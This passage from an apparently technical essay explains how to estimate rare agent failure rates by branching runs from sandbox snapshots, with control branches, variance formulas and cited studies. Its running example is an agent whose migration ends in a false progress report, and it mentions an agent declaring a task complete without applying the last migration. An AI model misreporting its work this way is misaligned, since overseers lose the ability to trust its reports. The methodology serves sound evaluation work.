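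Over 4,320 runs, the harness recorded a success rate of 94.3 percent. Chen then repeated the recorded tool calls on clean databases and got 65.5 percent. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals, so the corrected figure is well supported. The error affected some agents more than others, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third of four, although its original lead was too small to be meaningful.

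In the migration, a grader like this could ruin a snapshot. If the tester runs it at step 180 to check progress and then saves the sandbox, every branch may start from a finished database.

Two tests catch this kind of fault and take little effort: grading the same finished run twice to see whether the verdict changes, and comparing the environment's state before and after grading. Chen also planted 57 faults in graders, and a set of eight checks caught 54 of them. The three misses were the same fault in three settings. The faulty grader suppressed its own errors, so the relevant check recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A check that couldn't run should be recorded as unknown, not as a pass.

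### A control branch that repeats the original action

A failure can disappear by chance after a change, as in the lucky reruns described earlier. To allow for this, the tester needs a control branch, in which the harness restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use such controls to score how well models diagnose failed runs. The runs come from a simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The benchmark rebuilds the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and checks that every result matches byte for byte. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action. The score is

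effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

When Canale and Soulis picked a random step in each of 62 failed runs and repeated the original action, the agent then succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. They had already excluded runs that often succeeded when replayed from the first irreversible action, such as a refund.

In one 44-step run, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. The table shows three of the proposed repairs.

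| Step | Replacement action | Successes after it | Successes in the control |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 34 | Look up another order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The repair at step 34 seems useful, since three of five continuations succeeded, but at step 42 the agent also succeeded three times in five without a repair. The new refund at step 42 probably made things worse, which the tester couldn't have seen without the control. Five continuations are too few to judge a single repair, so averages over all 62 runs are more reliable. Even if both actions led to success half the time, their counts would differ by two or more in about a third of such comparisons.

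Suppose the tester replaces the action at step 172 of the migration with the missing comparison, and the false report appears in 5 of 100 branches. If the report appears in 60 of 100 control branches, the change reduces its rate by 55 percentage points. Comparing the changed branches only with the live run, which contained the report, could make the reduction seem to be 95 points.

When the change being tested adds a message to the history, the control run should add one too. Pakhomov and colleagues tested an uninformative note of the same length. It had no detectable effect on AgentCE-Bench, but it raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on AppWorld by 6.7 points.

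A tester who runs a control branch still needs the comparison with the live run, because anything the restore loses is missing from both sets of branches. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that if she restores the two sets separately, she also has to check that they start from the same state.

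## When branching costs less than starting again

Even if a restored state passes these checks, branching from it may be a poor use of the budget. A new run of the migration takes 200 steps, while a branch from a snapshot at step 180 takes only 20. But branches from that snapshot all share the same first 180 steps, so each adds less information than a new run would.

### Variance between states and within them

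Suppose the tester wants to know how often migrations end in a false report. She starts N runs, saves each at step 180 whatever happens later, and continues each one K times. Let pᵢ be the probability of a false report from saved state i. If the branches meet the conditions for unbiased sampling given earlier, the share of continuations with a false report has variance

Var = B/N + W/(NK)

B is the variance of pᵢ between saved states. Some migrations reach step 180 in a risky position, and a sample of N runs may include too many or too few of them. W is the average variance within a state, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which arises because two continuations from the same snapshot can end differently. Branching averages out only the variation within states, so K divides only W.

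*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same two terms for benchmark questions that a model answers several times. The terms follow from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity into the variance between group means and the average variance within groups. For an overall failure rate p, the two terms add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single full run.

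Say that one saved state in ten has a 10 percent chance of a false report and the rest have none. The overall rate is 1 percent, and

B = 0.1 × 0.1² − 0.01² = 0.0009

W = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

With 100 runs and ten continuations of each, the test takes 100 × (180 + 10 × 20) = 38,000 steps. Each live run's ending counts as one of its ten continuations, since the tester didn't choose the run for how it ended. The two terms are 0.000009 each, so the standard error is about 0.42 percentage points. The same 38,000 steps would cover 190 full runs, with a standard error of about 0.72 points. She would need 550 full runs, or 110,000 steps, to reach 0.42 points without branching.

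Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of repeats for a fixed budget. In the migration's terms, with a cost of c_start to reach the saved state and c_branch for each continuation, it is

K = √(W × c_start / (B × c_branch))

Here that is √(10 × 9), or about 9.5. The exact number matters little, because with the same budget, either five or 20 continuations per state would give a standard error of about 0.45 points.

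That is fortunate, because the tester can't easily measure B and W in advance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each problem, but for a failure this rare, a pilot of 20 migrations with three continuations each would contain no false reports 58 percent of the time.

### When the advantage shrinks

Branching early saves few steps. From step 20, each branch still has 180 steps to run, so 38,000 steps cover about 21 starts with ten branches each. Even if every state at step 20 had the same risk (B = 0), the standard error would be 0.69 points, only slightly better than the 0.72 from full runs.

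Restores can also use up the saving from branching. Those that Dong and colleagues timed were short next to 20 model calls, but restoring the payment service could take far longer if the tester has to set up a test account or reverse earlier changes for every branch. If each restore used as much of the budget as 20 steps, the standard error for the same budget would rise from 0.42 to 0.52 points. If it used as much as 180 steps, she should start a new migration instead, which would use the same amount as a branch and also give her a new state.

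Counting steps understates the compute that late branches use, because the context grows with each step. If each step adds 500 tokens and the server has no prefix cache, the last 20 steps make up 10 percent of a run's steps but process 19 percent of its prompt tokens. The tester could have run about 270 full migrations, instead of 190, with the prompt tokens that the branched test used. Their standard error would have been 0.60 points, which is still larger than the branched test's, but by less than the step count suggests.

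Saving snapshots also takes time. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time snapshots saved coding agents recovering from a failure. The first snapshot saved 100 seconds, net of the 4.4 seconds needed to create it. A second, taken one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable time. The runs had only three or four steps, with about three quarters of the work in the first, so these results are weak evidence about a 200-step migration. They do suggest that an extra snapshot may not save more time than it takes to create. Shen and colleagues took a snapshot every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that, and rebuilt the steps in between by rerunning recorded commands.

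The largest effect comes from differences between the saved states. The table compares four situations with the same overall failure rate of 1 percent. In each, 190 full runs would give a standard error of 0.72 percentage points.

| Risk at step 180 | B | W | Standard error, 100 runs with 10 branches each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every state has a 1% chance | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.31 points |
| One state in 10 has a 10% chance | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.42 points |
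| One state in 50 has a 50% chance | 0.0049 | 0.005 | 0.73 points |
| One state in 100 is certain to fail | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.99 points |

In the last row, all ten branches from a state end the same way, so nine of them are wasted.

As a run goes on, more of its outcome is settled, and variance moves from W to B. A later branch point therefore makes the branches shorter but leaves less room for their outcomes to differ. If the agent's decision at step 172 about whether to skip the comparison settles the outcome, branching at step 180 is the case in the last row of the table. Branching at step 170, before that decision, makes each branch ten steps longer. If the risks at that point are those in the second row, the standard error is 0.47 points for the same budget.

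There is some evidence that agents' outcomes are often settled early. In the failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the largest fall in the chance of success came at a median of 28 percent of the way through. A median of six steps after that fall, they could say with confidence that the chance was below 15 percent. They selected failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved, and they measured success on the whole task. A false statement in a progress report may depend more on what the model happens to write at that step, so the tester can't assume the 28 percent figure applies to the migration.

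### Why more branches can't replace more runs

The variance can't fall below B/N however many branches she adds, so with 100 starting runs the standard error will be at least 0.30 points. Raising K from 10 to 100 would reduce the standard error from 0.42 to about 0.31, but would take 218,000 steps in total. Using the same 218,000 steps for more starting runs, with ten branches each, would reduce it to 0.18.

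The problem is clearest with a single snapshot. A thousand branches from it would measure that state's risk accurately, but the estimate would be close to either 0 or 10 percent and almost never the correct overall rate of 1 percent.

Branching can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/B compared with running one continuation per state. In the migration example, this limit is 11, and ten branches per state give a factor of 5.5. The reduction may be much smaller in real tests. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median factor of 1.34, which would narrow a confidence interval by at most 14 percent. About 80 percent of the problems had the same result all five times. However, their B measures differences between problems, while the saved states in the migration all come from the same task and may differ less than separate problems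 do.

Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid this. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero each answer becomes fixed, so W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

To calculate the standard error correctly, the tester also has to average the results within each starting run, then use the spread of those 100 averages. If she treats the 1,000 continuations as independent, she gets a standard error of 0.31 points instead of 0.42. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent typically gave intervals half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems.

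### Branching more than once

The tester can branch at more than one step. She could run 100 migrations to step 100, split each in two, and split again at step 180. Gupta and Juneja (2026) study this for simulated random processes such as asset prices in *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation*. Splitting at fixed times keeps the estimate unbiased, and the variance that arises in each stage is divided by the number of paths running through that stage. If all stages cost the same, the number of paths in a stage should be proportional to the square root of the variance that arises there, except that the number can't fall from one stage to the next.

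They found that splitting typically reduced the error of an estimated distribution by 12 to 26 percent, compared with independent runs that used the same amount of computation. The 41 percent reduction in the migration example depends on a late branch point and on the risks chosen for the example, so a tester should probably expect a smaller reduction.

She can also give more branches to states that look risky, as long as each state still counts once in the average. If she could recognise the ten risky states among her 100 and split all 1,000 branches among them, the standard error would fall from 0.42 to about 0.31 points.

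*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automates this for text. It regularly shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to end in a rare failure. In weighted ensemble methods generally, when a path is split into ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of the path's weight, so the extra copies don't inflate the estimated rate. Liu and colleagues choose which texts to favour using the model's internal activity, which hosted services don't normally provide.

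### Searching for a solution

Branching can also get an agent to solve a task it has just failed. This takes only one success, so a search can favour promising states and abandon the others. Results from such searches don't show whether branching estimates failure rates well.

Graviet and Shah compared the two ways of using a token budget in October 2026. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandbox snapshots used in the experiment. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five Terminal-Bench tasks of medium difficulty, with five attempts at each task and a million tokens per attempt. In one condition, the agent could start afresh up to three times. In the other, it ran once from the beginning, then up to twice more from snapshots that looked promising based on file edits and test activity.

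Independent retries solved 17 of the 25 task attempts, and snapshot search solved six. Retries did better on all five tasks. This is a clear result for these tasks, and it goes against the vendor's interest, but it covers only one fairly cheap model. Graviet and Shah give four reasons for it:

- The first run and its branches shared one budget. A short first run left few good snapshots, and the branches often ran out of tokens before finishing a repair.
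- A snapshot preserved mistakes as well as progress. If it contained a plausible but wrong solution, the new agent tended to keep editing that solution.
- Each branch started with an empty model context, so the agent had to work out again how the code worked and what its predecessor had tried.
- File edits and passing tests were poor signs of real progress, so the search often returned to states that weren't worth continuing from.

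None of these reasons applies when a tester branches to estimate a failure rate. She gives every branch the budget the live run had left. She keeps the agent's context, and she wants to keep its mistakes because they are part of the situation she is measuring. She takes her snapshots at a fixed step instead of looking for promising ones.

On the database repair task described earlier, attempts from a snapshot succeeded four times out of five, while attempts from a Git diff and from a clean start failed all five times each. The successful attempts used only 21,000 to 41,000 of the 200,000 tokens available. Graviet and Shah built this task to depend on state that Git doesn't save, so the result shows that such state can be decisive but doesn't measure how often it is. In the one failed attempt from a snapshot, the database was there, but the agent declared the task complete without applying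 the last migration.

*SPROUT* shows that searching from snapshots can beat independent retries. The search restores the files and the matching context, and the model reviews its failed attempts to choose where to resume. On a set of long coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8 percent this way, compared with 68.1 percent in four independent attempts, and used less than half the tokens. However, during the review the model also saw details of which tests had failed, which it did not see in the independent attempts, and it wrote the first action of each branch. Without that action, it solved 49.6 percent, not far above the 42.5 percent for a single attempt. Much of the gain therefore came from this guidance, and a tester measuring a failure rate has to leave all of it out.

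### What a fresh context changes

Graviet and Shah gave their branches an empty context so that a new agent might try another approach. In a test that measures a failure rate, an empty context would replace the agent under test with one that has less information.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) measured the effect by having coding agents take over interrupted tasks. It compared pairs of runs with the same files and model, where only one run received the previous agent's record or notes. In repeated runs with a Qwen model, this information reduced the median number of agent events by 43 to 59 percent. It improved the share of solved tasks by less, and less consistently. A 20-step branch of the migration that starts without this information might therefore end before the agent writes its progress report.

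Replacing the context with a summary is a smaller change, but it can still affect the rest of the run. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restored AppWorld runs at 197 points where the harness had summarised the history. It continued the run from each point nine times with the summary and nine times with the text the summary had replaced. The summary made the continuations longer on average at 151 points, but by more than five steps at only 12. At 11 points, it lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. With nine continuations of each kind, many of the small differences could be due to chance, but drops in success rate that large are unlikely to be.

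Many harnesses summarise long histories automatically, and the migration harness may have done so before step 180. If so, the tester should save that summary and give every branch the same text. If the harness writes a new summary after each restore, some summaries may leave out that nobody has compared the orders yet, and the measured rate will include failures that the new summaries caused.
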